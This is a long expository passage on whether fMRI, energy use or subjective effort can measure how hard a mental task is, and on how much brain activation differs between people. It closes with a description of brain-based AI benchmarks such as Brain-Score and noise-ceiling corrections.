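There is good evidence that such a network exists. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, scanned 40 adults with fMRI on a reading task and between 13 and 16 of them on each of six others. Every task had an easier and a harder version:

| Task | Easier version | Harder version | People |
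|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and remembering | Sentences | Strings of invented words | 40 |
| Arithmetic | Add three numbers between 2 and 4 to a starting number | Add three numbers between 6 and 8 | 13 |
| Spatial memory | Remember four squares in a grid | Remember eight | 16 |
| Verbal memory | Remember four digits written as words | Remember eight | 13 |
| Odd digit out | The digit's position matches the correct button, as in 100 | It doesn't, as in 212 | 15 |
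| Odd word out | The same task with words such as LEFT | The same conflict with words | 14 |
| Stroop | Name the ink colour of an ordinary adjective | Name the ink colour of a colour word | 14 |

Earlier studies had mostly averaged brain maps across people, which can make two tasks appear to overlap even if they don't overlap in any one person's brain. For example, arithmetic might activate a spot slightly in front of the one for memory in Ana and slightly behind it in Ben, and the average map would show both tasks using the same region. Fedorenko and her co-authors avoided this by analyzing each person separately. Within 18 areas, nine on each side of the brain, they found the blocks that responded more to invented words than to sentences in that person, then measured the same blocks during the other six tasks.

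Most of the areas responded more to the harder version in at least six of the seven tasks. The main exceptions, which showed the effect in fewer tasks, were the left anterior cingulate and the part of the middle frontal gyrus just above the eyes, especially on the left. Fedorenko and colleagues call the whole set the multiple-demand system. By contrast, neighbouring language areas respond weakly or not at all to these demands, and a group of regions called the default mode network becomes less active when a task is demanding.

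This is the best case for reading hardness from the brain, but it only supports comparing two versions of the same task. Fedorenko and her co-authors didn't design the tasks to be comparable with one another, and they warn that differences in effect size between tasks may be hard to interpret. So the scans can't show whether remembering eight squares is harder than the Stroop task.

The researchers also knew which versions were harder before they looked at brain activity, because people made more errors on them and took longer. On the reading task, for example, people were right 80.3% of the time with invented words and 84.5% with sentences, and they took about 110 milliseconds longer with the invented words. The scans were consistent with this evidence. If a scan and the error rates conflicted on a new task, the experiment would provide no reason to believe the scan.

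Researchers don't always agree on which condition is the demanding one. *Fascinating neuroscience research reveals a key mechanism underlying human cognition* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Lucy Owen and Jeremy Manning of people who listened to a seven-minute story, either intact or with its paragraphs or words in random order. They treated the intact story as the most demanding condition because listeners have to follow it, whereas meaningful sentences were the easy condition in the reading task above. Both choices are sensible, since meaningless strings are hard to memorise, but someone who only listens to scrambled words has little to work out. "Demand" means different things in the two studies, and the researchers had to decide what it meant before they could interpret the scans.

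### Why able people can show less activation

If more activation meant harder thinking, people who are good at a task should show less activation. The psychologist Richard Haier found something like this in 1988 with PET, a scan that tracks radioactive glucose to show how much fuel each part of the brain is using. People with higher intelligence scores used less glucose. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.84 in different brain areas. Haier's explanation, quoted in *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System*, was that poor performers use extra circuits, some of which don't help or even get in the way. This became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis.

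Later evidence has been mixed. In a 2009 review of 54 studies, Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink found that 29 supported the hypothesis, 16 supported it only under certain conditions, and 9 found the opposite, with more activation in more intelligent people. One of the conditions is task difficulty. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* summarises research in which able people show less activation than others on easy or moderate tasks but more on hard ones. A plausible reason is that people who expect to fail don't invest much effort.

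Dunst and colleagues tested whether able people show less brain activation because the same problem is easier for them. They scanned 28 people with an average IQ of 93 and 30 people with an average IQ of 123 while they completed number series. One medium item was 16, 10, 15, 30, 24, 29, where the rule is to subtract 6, add 5 and double, so the next number is 58. The lower-IQ group received easy and medium items, and the higher-IQ group received medium and hard ones. The researchers used a Rasch model to choose items so that each group was expected to solve about 80% of its easier set and 50% of its harder set. The actual rates were lower but similar across groups, at 62% and 48% for the lower-IQ group and 68% and 45% for the higher-IQ group.

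With difficulty matched to the person in this way, Dunst and colleagues found no reliable difference in brain activation between the groups. On the medium items, which both groups attempted, they found a difference in the right insula, a region involved in attention. Its activity was lower during the number series than during a simple control task, and this drop was larger in the group with higher IQs.

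In item response theory's terms, this suggests that activation depends on the gap between a person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *b*, rather than on *b* alone. A scanner would then measure how hard 17 × 24 is for Ana, and the result could differ for someone else. But the evidence is fragile. The insula result met only a lenient statistical threshold. Finding a difference in one comparison and none in another also doesn't establish that the two comparisons differ. An earlier PET study by Gerald Larson and colleagues also matched difficulty to the person, but found that glucose use rose in the more able group and fell in the average group when the task became harder. Dunst and colleagues suggest that differences in scanners, tasks and difficulty levels might explain the conflicting results.

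If practice makes a task easier, it should also lower activation. In *MRI assessment of cortical thickness and functional activity changes in adolescent girls*, Haier, Karama and colleagues (2009) had 15 girls play the puzzle game Tetris for about an hour and a half a week over three months. Among the 11 with usable scans, activation during the game fell afterwards, mostly in frontal areas. None of the decreases survived the stricter of two statistical corrections. They may also partly reflect familiarity with the scanner, because the study compared the girls with their own earlier scans. The company that licenses Tetris paid for the study. Haier and colleagues note that other practice studies have found both increases and decreases in activation.

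### When activation stops rising

Activation may also stop increasing once a task becomes too hard. Researchers usually study this with the *n*-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one *n* places earlier. The 1-back version is easy, but the 3-back version is hard for most people because they have to keep updating a list of three letters.

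*Feasibility of fNIRS for assessing n-back task-related prefrontal cortex oxygenation* cites an fMRI study in which activity at the front of the brain increased up to 3-back and then declined, and a study that found the turning point at 2-back. The decline may mean that working memory has reached its capacity or that people have stopped trying. In *Pushing the Limits*, however, activation levelled off without falling, staying about the same from 2-back to 3-back everywhere except the insula. *Sensitivity of fNIRS to cognitive state and load* reports a steady increase from 1-back to 3-back.

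These findings could be compatible if people reach their limits at different points, since a study that stops at 3-back can't detect a decline that begins later. But this makes the idea hard to refute, because any steady increase could be the early part of a curve that eventually turns down. Stronger evidence comes from groups who should reach their limits at different loads. *The impact of age on load-related dorsolateral prefrontal cortex activation* tested adults of different ages on a spatial memory task at three levels of load. At the lowest level, activation in part of the prefrontal cortex increased with age, and people with more activation made more errors. At the two higher levels, both activation and accuracy decreased with age. This is what we'd expect if activation follows the same curve in older people but starts to fall at a lower load.

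A curve that rises and falls creates an obvious problem for measurement. Suppose that the signal depends on how heavily a problem loads a particular person, according to the made-up formula

signal = load × (4 − load)

where load runs from 0, for no work at all, to 4, for someone who is completely overwhelmed. Carla, an expert at mental arithmetic, works out 17 × 24 with a load of 1, so her signal is 1 × 3 = 3. Dan, a struggling novice, has a load of 3 because he keeps losing track of the intermediate results. His signal is 3 × 1 = 3. Ana, with a load of 2, has a signal of 4. The scanner would give the same reading for the person who finds the sum easiest and the person who finds it hardest, and a higher reading for the person in between.

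We could tell Carla and Dan apart by checking their answers and timing them, but then we'd be relying on the older measures. We could also give them a harder sum. If it added 1 to each person's load, Carla's signal would rise to 4 and Dan's would fall to 0. This test makes better use of the scanner, but we'd have to know in advance that the second sum is harder.

### A signal without a unit

Even when activation rises steadily, its measured size depends on the baseline. Fedorenko and colleagues express it as a percentage change from the signal while people look at a cross on the screen, and other researchers use other baselines. Suppose the raw signal from one region is 1,000 while Ana looks at a cross, 1,010 while she works out 7 × 4, and 1,020 while she works out 17 × 24. The increases are 1% and 2%, so the second problem seems to produce twice as much activation as the first. But if the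 baseline were silent counting, which might raise the signal to 1,005, the increases would be about 0.5% and 1.5%, and the second problem would seem to produce three times as much.

Only the difference between the two sums stays roughly the same, at about 1%. In Stevens's terms, this is at best an interval scale, so "twice as much activation" has no fixed meaning. The scale also measures blood oxygen, not hardness. A 1% rise needn't reflect the same amount of nerve activity everywhere, because the signal depends on both blood flow and how much oxygen the tissue consumes. Epp concludes in a doctoral thesis that the signal's size can't be used to compare nerve activity between regions of one brain, let alone between people.

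Later work suggests that the fMRI signal may sometimes rise where brain activity falls, or the reverse. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary fMRI signal during several tasks. In about 40% of the blocks where the fMRI signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction. The mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, so it isn't clear how much it affects the regions that Fedorenko and colleagues studied. Epp's team recommends measuring oxygen consumption itself, which would give the readings a physical unit, but someone would still have to connect that unit to hardness.

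### Working backwards from an active region

Researchers also use scans to infer what kind of thinking someone is doing. If a region becomes active when people hold numbers in mind, and the same region is active while Ben multiplies, it's tempting to conclude that Ben is holding numbers in mind. This is called reverse inference. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack explained in 2006 why it is often weak, using Bayes' rule:

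P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

- M means that the task uses a particular mental process, such as holding numbers in mind.
- A means that the region is active.
- P(M) is how probable the process was before anyone looked at the scan.
- P(M | A) is how probable the process is, given that the region is active.
- P(A | M) and P(A | not M) are how often the region is active in tasks that use the process and in tasks that don't.

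Suppose the process was 50% probable before the scan, and the region is active in 90% of tasks that use the process. If the region is active in only 10% of other tasks, seeing it active raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. But if it is active in 80% of other tasks, the probability rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. In that case the scan adds almost no evidence, even though the region nearly always responds to the process.

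The multiple-demand system is close to the second case. The same regions respond to arithmetic, to remembering locations and to suppressing a habitual response in the Stroop task. Activity in these regions while Ben multiplies could mean that he is holding 425 in mind, subtracting 17, or resisting the urge to give 425 as his answer. The inference is weak mainly when it relies on the overall level of activity, because, as Fedorenko and colleagues point out, finer patterns within these regions carry information about particular stimuli, responses and tasks.

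Because many kinds of demanding task activate the network, its activity is better evidence of demand in general than of any one process. If it were active in 90% of demanding tasks and 20% of easy ones, and both kinds were equally common, activity would raise the probability that a task was demanding from 50% to about 82%. That could be useful for monitoring whether someone is working hard. But it doesn't show how demanding the task is, or separate the effort a sum required from the effort Ben chose to put into it.

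It also complicates comparisons like the earlier one between subtraction and multiplication, where one task may simply be harder. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest adding a demanding task unrelated to the question under study and checking whether it activates the same region.

### The energy cost of thinking

Energy looks more promising as a scale because it has a true zero and a standard unit, the joule. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Most of that goes on upkeep and on activity unrelated to any immediate task. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that a goal-directed task increases the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5%. *The restless brain* traces the idea that thinking uses little extra energy back to work done more than fifty years earlier by Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and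 others.

The brain runs on about 17 watts, according to Jamadar and her co-authors, so an extra 5% is about 0.85 watts. If Ana takes 20 seconds to work out 17 × 24, her brain uses about 17 joules on top of the 340 it would have used anyway. An hour of such sums would use about 3,060 extra joules, or roughly 0.7 of a food calorie.

Because the brain's power varies so little, measuring the energy a task uses would mostly give the same results as timing it. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a sum that takes twice as long will use about twice the energy. The comparison also depends on the baseline. Suppose two tasks take the same time, but one raises the brain's energy consumption by 2.5% and the other by 5%. The second uses twice as much energy if we count only the increase, but about 2.4% more if we count everything the brain uses.

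The difference between easy and hard tasks may be smaller still. Jamadar and colleagues describe an experiment that combined PET with fMRI. The relationship between glucose use and the coordination of brain regions changed mainly when people went from resting to an easy task, and only slightly more when the task got harder. This result is about how the two measurements are related, not total energy use, but it suggests that the largest metabolic change comes from starting a task.

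Some researchers think the small overall figure is misleading. *Mental Work Requires Physical Energy* argues that the increases within particular brain regions are substantial, and *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* cites animal studies in which cognitive tasks depleted glucose in specific regions. These increases are compatible with the small overall figure, because a large increase in a small region barely changes the whole brain's total. But local energy use is still a poor measure of hardness, since it could rank watching a flashing checkerboard above doing a sum. Intense visual stimulation has one of the clearest local effects, and it can lower glucose in the visual cortex of someone who feels no effort.

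### How hard it feels

Perhaps hardness is how demanding a task feels to the person doing it. Otto (2026) distinguishes this experience from the effort people exert, which researchers usually assess through performance, heart rate or pupil size. The two don't always match. If Dan stops trying to multiply, his pupils will shrink back, as Carla's do when she finds the answer, but he may still say that the problem was horrible. Carla and Ben might both get 408 in the same time while only Ben feels strain. Otto adds that neuroscientists have no agreed account of why mental effort feels burdensome.

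Economists' methods can put a number on mental effort without asking anyone to rate it. In effort discounting experiments, people choose between an easy task for a small payment and a harder one for more. Suppose Ana would be equally happy to do a page of easy sums for $1 or a page of problems like 17 × 24 for $1.60. She needs an extra 60 cents to accept the added difficulty. This method can detect a difference in effort even for people who could do both pages perfectly, whereas their failure rates would be the same on both.

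Dollars have a true zero, but the extra pay Ana wants still depends on her circumstances as well as on the arithmetic. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* discusses a theory that effort feels unpleasant because focusing on one task means giving up others. If so, Ana might want 60 cents extra on a busy afternoon and nothing extra on a dull train journey. Someone who enjoys mental arithmetic might accept less money for the harder page, which would give it a negative price although it took longer and produced more mistakes.

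## How much brain activity differs between people doing the same task

If everyone's brain responded the same way to multiplying 17 by 24, a researcher could record that response once and use it as a standard. Anyone who showed the same pattern would presumably be doing the same kind of thinking. Whether such a standard is possible depends on how much brain activity differs between people doing the same task, and how much of that difference is measurement noise.

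Researchers usually measure these differences by correlating two contrast maps, which means calculating how closely their activation values rise and fall together from one location to the next. A correlation of 1 means the patterns are identical apart from their overall strength, and 0 means they are unrelated. If Ben's activation were exactly twice Ana's everywhere, their maps would still correlate perfectly.

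### Fifty people judging coloured dots

Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the contribution of subject and group factors in brain activation*, scanned 50 people who saw a cloud of red and blue dots for half a second, decided which colour was more common, and rated their confidence. Most of them did this 768 times in one session. To measure within-person reliability, the researchers made one map of brain activity from each person's odd-numbered trials and another from the even-numbered ones. The two maps correlated at 0.81 on average. Each person's full map correlated at 0.72 with the average of the other 49 people's maps.

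These figures aren't directly comparable, even though they look close. Averaging 49 maps removes most of the noise and most of what is unique to each person, so any one person's map will resemble the average more than it resembles another person's map. If Ana's and Ben's maps each correlate at 0.72 with the pattern everyone shares, and have nothing else in common, we'd expect them to correlate with each other at only about 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52.

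Nakuci and colleagues used a simulation to separate what people share from what is individual and from noise. Leaving out some terms for response time and confidence, the activation at one location on one trial is

activation = (*w*<sub>shared</sub> × S) + (*w*<sub>individual</sub> × I) + N

- S is a random number drawn once for each location. It is the same for every person and every trial.
- I is drawn separately for each location and each person, but stays the same across that person's trials.
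- N is noise, drawn afresh for each location, person and trial, with its weight fixed at 1.
- The two *w*'s are the weights that the researchers wanted to estimate.

Averaging over one person's trials reduces N but not S or I, so increasing the weight of either S or I makes the person's odd and even maps more alike. Averaging over many people also removes most of I, so a person's map resembles the group's mainly because of S. Since the two weights affect reliability and similarity differently, the researchers could search for the weights that made the simulated data match the real data.

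The best weights were 0.170 for the shared factor and 0.150 for the individual one. Variation is proportional to the square of the weight, so about 56% of the stable variation in a person's map was shared by everyone and 44% was specific to that person. With the terms for response time and confidence included, noise made up about 92% of the variation on a single trial in the model. The maps were reliable only because each one averaged hundreds of trials.

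We can roughly check the 56% without the simulation. The reliability of 0.81 is for half the data. The standard formula for doubling the length of a test gives 2 × 0.81 / (1 + 0.81), or about 0.90, for all the data. Without noise, a person's map would correlate with the group's at about 0.72 / √0.90 ≈ 0.76. Squaring this shows that about 58% of the stable variation is shared.

Nakuci and colleagues also mapped the difference between fast and slow responses, which is closer to a map of hardness. These maps had a reliability of 0.74 and a similarity to the group of 0.69. In the model, individual factors had more weight (0.123) than shared ones (0.091), which would mean that people share only about 35% of the stable variation. But the rough check gives 56% again, so I wouldn't read much into the difference in weights. The choice of analysis seems to matter more. When the researchers averaged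 response times over sets of eight trials, individual maps had very little in common with the group's, although they were still fairly reliable within each person.

The shared part varied across the brain. Activation changed in a consistent direction across large parts of the brain, and at some locations in all 50 people. The most strongly activated tenth of each brain was mostly towards the back. At some locations it overlapped in 98% of people, compared with at most about 28% for unrelated maps.

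### Two people and 22 tasks

The dot study compared the task with a background period, so its maps included activity from looking at a screen and pressing buttons, which probably activate similar areas in everyone. *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people* (Michon, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 tasks that require people to hold things in mind, switch between rules or suppress a response. Many of its comparisons were between two versions of a task with the same sights and movements.

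In one study, researchers scanned only two women, for about 12 hours each. Both did every task on two separate days, and the researchers calculated 112 contrast maps from each set of scans. On average, the same woman's maps from different days correlated at 0.37, while the two women's maps correlated at 0.18. During one task, a region of the left temporal lobe became more active in one woman and less active in the other.

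Because two people could easily be an unusual pair, Michon and colleagues also calculated the similarity between people in an existing dataset of 55 participants who had done four such tasks. The average was 0.20, which is good evidence that the two women were not unusually different from each other. But the analysis of the larger dataset did not include repeat sessions, so the 0.37 is still based on only two people. The very strong statistical result for the gap between 0.37 and 0.18 also treats the 112 maps as the sample, so it shows that these two women differed consistently but doesn't measure how much people differ in general.

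A correlation of 0.18 sounds as if the two women had almost nothing in common, but noise would make even identical brains look different. The usual correction divides the correlation between two measurements by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both women's maps have a reliability of 0.37, this gives

0.18 / √(0.37 × 0.37) = 0.18 / 0.37 ≈ 0.49

Without noise, two people's maps might correlate at about 0.49. In the dot study's model, this correlation is the proportion of stable variation that the two people share. The two studies therefore roughly agree, at 49% and between 56% and 58%, even though their raw figures of 0.18 and 0.72 are far apart.

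The correction depends on several assumptions. It treats the noise in each scan as independent, and it treats every change in a person between the two days as noise. If one of the women had found a better method by the second day, the correction would overstate how similar the two were on any given day. It also divides one average by another, which hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the median correlations for some of them, with the ratio as a rough corrected figure:

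| Task | Same person | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter *n*-back | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Keeping two counts and switching between them | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Stroop with colour words | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Sternberg's memory task, with letters | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Item recognition | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Inhibiting, switching and updating | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
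| Withholding a response to the letter X | 0.12 | −0.07 | – |

A true correlation can't be above 1, so the 1.06 shows how rough these ratios are when reliability is low. The maps for the last task are too unreliable for a ratio to be worth calculating.

Item recognition and Sternberg's task are the most puzzling pair. In both, people see some letters, then one more, and say whether it was among the first ones. The main difference that Michon and colleagues describe is that item recognition uses capitals for the first letters and lower case for the last. Yet the two women's maps correlated at 0.29 on one task and 0.02 on the other. The change of case might let people use different methods, or the tasks might have had different control conditions. The 0.02 correlation is not enough to conclude that people remember letters in completely different ways.

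### Comparing how tasks relate to each other

Ana's and Ben's maps could correlate poorly just because the same functions sit in slightly different places in their brains. In *Cortical representational geometry of diverse tasks reveals subject-specific and subject-invariant cognitive structures*, Nakai, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025) used a comparison that depends less on location. They scanned 59 people for half an hour while they did 25 short tasks, such as remembering letters, recalling yesterday's dinner, judging whether a voice was sad, and pressing buttons quickly.

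For each person, the researchers estimated the activation pattern for each of 25 tasks and calculated a similarity score for each of the 300 pairs of patterns. If remembering letters and looking at a photograph produced similar patterns in one person, that pair would get a high score, wherever in the brain those patterns were. The researchers then compared the 300 scores between people.

The numbers from the two halves of a session correlated at 0.928 for the same person and 0.636 for different people. Dividing the second correlation by the first, as before, gives about 0.69. The differences between people were consistent enough that the researchers correctly matched the two halves of all 59 people's sessions, and 14 of the tasks were enough to do this.

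Some of the agreement between people is unsurprising, because the tasks differed in what people saw and heard. Anyone's brain will probably respond more similarly to two pictures than to a picture and a voice. Nakai and colleagues also repeated the comparison within small patches of the brain. In frontal and parietal areas, people agreed more about how the tasks related to each other than would be expected from their activation patterns alone. Around the areas for touch and movement, they agreed less than expected. So people may organise demanding tasks in similar ways even where their activation patterns differ. But this result depends on a correction that the researchers derived from a simulation, because similar activation patterns also tend to make the relations between tasks look similar.

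### Several patterns in the same person

Activation also varies a good deal from trial to trial within one person. In *Multiple brain activation patterns for the same perceptual decision-making task* (2025), Nakuci, Yeon and colleagues looked for structure in what the earlier model had treated as noise. They used three experiments, with 50, 39 and 40 people. Participants again judged red and blue dots in the first experiment, and judged moving dots in the other two. The researchers estimated an activation map for each of more than 75,000 trials and used an algorithm to group trials with similar maps.

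The algorithm found three groups of trials in each of the first two experiments and two in the third. Every participant had a substantial number of trials in every group, so the groups did not simply reflect different kinds of people. One group in each experiment showed strong activation in the default mode network, which usually becomes less active during demanding tasks. It made up about 30%, 36% and 47% of trials in the three experiments.

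Accuracy didn't differ reliably between the patterns of brain activity in any of the experiments. Speed and confidence differed slightly, but not consistently. In the second experiment, for instance, the fastest responses came with the default mode pattern. A researcher who took activity in that network as a sign of lost concentration would often have been wrong.

An algorithm that sorts trials into groups may split up a continuous range, and Nakuci and colleagues accept that this could have happened here. The patterns themselves still seem to be real. A classifier trained on the groups from half the participants assigned 87% of the other half's trials to the same groups that the algorithm had found there independently. The researchers also found almost no relationship between the groups and head movement.

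The result was weaker for memory. On the *n*-back task, the algorithm found three groups, but two were fairly similar and the third was small and possibly due to movement. In The Transmitter's *During decision making brain shows multiple distinct subtypes of activity*, the neuroscientist Jonas Obleser speculates that there are few alternative ways to approach recall. That might explain why one person's trials look alike, but it fits less well with the two women Michon and colleagues scanned. Within each woman, the *n*-back maps were the most consistent of all, but the correlation between the two women's maps was only 0.26.

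### Ranking people by how much they activate

Suppose a researcher compares how strongly the same brain region responds in Ana and in Ben to find out which of them finds 17 × 24 harder. This comparison requires a different kind of reliability, because the ranking of people has to stay the same from one scan to the next. The correlations between whole maps don't establish that it does. Ana and Ben could each have a very consistent pattern across the brain and still swap places in any one region if their levels there were nearly equal.

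Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, combined 90 experiments in which about 1,000 people in total each did a task twice in a scanner. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, as Hedge and colleagues did for the Stroop effect. It averaged 0.397 in the experiments that reported all their estimates and 0.705 in the 13 that reported only estimates above some threshold. Leaving out the low estimates makes the measures look more reliable than they are.

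If people's activation levels follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.397 means that two scans would agree about which of two people had more activation roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a reliability of 0.9, they would agree about 86% of the time.

These experiments used many tasks, and some relied on outdated scanners and methods of analysis, so the low average might have hidden some reliable measures. Elliott and colleagues therefore also analysed newer data from 45 people in the Human Connectome Project and 20 in a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand. Across 11 tasks, reliability in the region that each task was supposed to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Measurements of brain structure from the same people were very reliable, with a reliability above 0.93 for average cortical thickness, so the scanners were evidently working. Elliott and colleagues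 blame the tasks, which researchers had designed to produce the same response in everyone, making this another example of the reliability paradox.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* that the reliability of fMRI depends on what researchers measure. In a preprint of the reply, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, they criticise the reliance on average activation in single regions. Measures that combine information from many locations had reliabilities above 0.75 over short periods in eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional pictures. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2021) examined one such measure in 295 people in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based Neurologic Pain Signature*.

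The researchers disagree less than their titles suggest. Elliott and colleagues had already written that no single figure applies to every fMRI measure, and had recommended combining many locations. They also recommended collecting more data from each person, as researchers do in precision imaging, where they scan a few people for many hours instead of many people briefly. Michon and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind by Braga and Buckner, who found that some networks that look single in group averages split into several in individuals.

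The reply is encouraging for measuring hardness but doesn't settle much, because pain has an obvious external cause that researchers can control, such as the temperature of a hot plate. They would need separate evidence that a measure combining many brain locations can reliably rank people by how hard they find a sum.

### Why the maps differ

Noise can't fully explain the differences between people, because it also affects repeated scans of one person. If noise were the only difference between the two women's maps, maps from different women would have correlated about as well as maps from the same woman. More scanning would probably widen the gap. With ten times as much data per session, the standard formula predicts that the correlation within a person would rise from 0.37 to about 0.85, but the correlation between the two women only from 0.18 to about 0.42. This prediction assumes that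 noise averages out in the usual way, which the women's data give some reason to doubt. They did one task, which combined inhibiting, switching and updating, for four or five ten-minute runs per session, and its maps still correlated at only 0.17 within a person.

Differences in anatomy are harder to rule out. Before comparing people, researchers stretch each brain scan to fit a common template, but the folds of the brain don't mark exactly where each function is. Ana's region for holding numbers in mind might end up several millimetres in front of Ben's. Nakuci and colleagues tested for this in the first dot study by blurring the maps. If small misalignments explained the differences between people, heavy blurring should have made their maps look much more alike. But the ratio of individual to shared weight for the task stayed between 0.8 and 1.21 whether they blurred over 5 or 20 millimetres.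 This counts against small misalignments as the explanation, but blurring can't correct for regions that are far apart or arranged differently.

Michon and colleagues controlled for anatomy more directly. They measured the thickness, area and folding of the cortex at each location and removed any similarity in activation that these measurements could predict. The women's responses were still much more consistent within a person than between them. However, two brains with identical folds could still perform the same function in different places.

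A better test aligns brains by how they respond instead of by their shape. In hyperalignment, researchers use one set of scans to match locations in two people's brains that respond similarly, then check whether this improves the match on other scans. Nakai and colleagues didn't use it, but they cite earlier studies in which it made one person's activity easier to predict from another's and patterns specific to each person easier to detect. This suggests that location explains only part of the difference between people.

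Some of the remaining variation probably comes from differences in strategy. The earlier studies of arithmetic found different activation when people calculated an answer than when they remembered it, and a 2012 study by Michael Miller and colleagues reported that people's cognitive styles and strategies predicted how similar their brain activity was. Michon and colleagues tried to prevent such differences by giving very specific instructions and time to practise, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the two women used different processes or the same processes in different parts of the brain.

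An experiment could separate these possibilities by having one person change strategy. For example, Ana could learn Ben's method. If her map then became much more like his, their original difference was largely one of strategy. If it stayed as different as before, the cause would more likely be how their brains are arranged.

The last possibility is degeneracy, which in biology means that different structures can produce the same result. Ana and Ben might go through the same steps using different circuits, or Ana might use one circuit on Monday and another on Tuesday. Nakuci and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the several patterns they found within each person, and compare it to driving home by different routes. Differences in anatomy can't explain those patterns, since each person's brain is the same on every trial, but changes in attention could. Trials with the same pattern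 tended to follow one another, as we'd expect if people's state of mind changed slowly during the session.

Scans of healthy people are poor evidence for degeneracy because they don't show whether an active circuit was needed for the task. Stronger evidence would come from patients who can still do a task after damage to a circuit that other people use for it, or from briefly disrupting that circuit in healthy people. Degeneracy can also be hard to distinguish from a difference in strategy. In 2008, Mohamed Seghier and colleagues described differences in how people use two brain networks to read familiar words aloud. If one network sounded words out and the other recognised them whole, we could reasonably call that a difference in strategy.

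### What varied activation rules out

These results show that people who do a task properly don't all produce the same complete activation map, so a single map can't serve as the yardstick. The average participant in the dot study correlated at 0.72 with the rest of the group, so a benchmark that required a correlation of 0.8 with the average map would fail the typical human. Noise explains some of the shortfall, but individual differences also contribute. By the rough calculation above, even a noise-free map would reach only about 0.76.

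A measure based only on the brain activity people share would be more realistic. Huang (2024), in *The Commonality and Individuality of Human Brains When Performing Tasks*, scanned nine people while they read words, looked at a striped pattern or tapped their fingers. Maps of one person's brain activity could be used to identify which task another person was doing 65% of the time for reading, 90% for looking at the pattern and 100% for tapping, compared with 33% by chance. The study was very small, but it shows that brains can differ considerably and still have enough in common to identify a task. Accuracy was lowest for reading, and mental arithmetic may well be more like reading than finger tapping.

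Ana and Ben could do the same calculation in the same way but in different parts of the brain, so differences between their maps don't show that they compute different things. Similar maps wouldn't establish that they compute the same thing either, because many different networks can, in theory, produce the same pattern of activity (Rasero, 2024). Asking Ana and Ben how they got their answers, or looking at their mistakes, would be a better way to find out whether they use the same method. If Ben forgets to subtract 17, he will answer 425, but Ana is unlikely to make that error.

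Differences in brain activity between people don't rule out measuring how hard a task is. Failure rates and response times don't depend on where in the brain the activity occurs. A measure based on activation could also work, as long as each person's own signal rose with difficulty. Fedorenko and colleagues allowed for the variation by locating the multiple-demand network separately in each person. Ana's signal might rise in one spot and Ben's a centimetre away, and both would still show that 17 × 24 demands more than 7 × 4. But the variation makes it much harder to tell from a scan which of them found 17 × 24 harder.

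## Benchmarks that compare AI systems with brains

Although people's brains differ, some researchers have built benchmarks that judge an AI system by how closely it resembles a brain as well as by its answers. Others look for general properties of the cortex or compare only computing power.

### Predicting brain activity from a model's activity

The best-known brain-based benchmark is Brain-Score, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced in *Brain-Score* (2018) to compare artificial neural networks with the parts of the brain that recognise objects. Its main component works like this:

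1. Researchers show photographs to monkeys and record how strongly neurons respond in V4 and IT, two areas of the visual cortex.
2. They give the same photographs to an artificial network and record the activity of its units.
3. Using some of the photographs, they find the weighted sum of unit activities that best predicts each neuron's response.
4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining photographs, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

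*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a version in which the score for each area is the median correlation over its neurons. The overall score averages the V4 score, the IT score, a score for predicting when IT neurons settle on an object's category, and a score for behaviour. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) explains that the behavioural score measures whether a network can predict which images people get right and wrong. A network that recognised every photograph could therefore score lower on behaviour than one that made the same mistakes as people.

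Even a perfect model can't predict noise, so researchers usually divide the correlation by a noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling for responses averaged over *n* presentations of the same images:

ceiling = √(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / *n*))

Suppose a neuron's true response varies between photographs with a variance of 1, each recording adds noise with a variance of 4, and researchers average four recordings per photograph. The ceiling is √(1 / (1 + 1)), or about 0.71. If a model's predictions correlate with the averaged recordings at 0.45, its score is 0.45 / 0.71, or about 0.64. Squaring this shows that the model accounts for about 40% of the variation it could explain.

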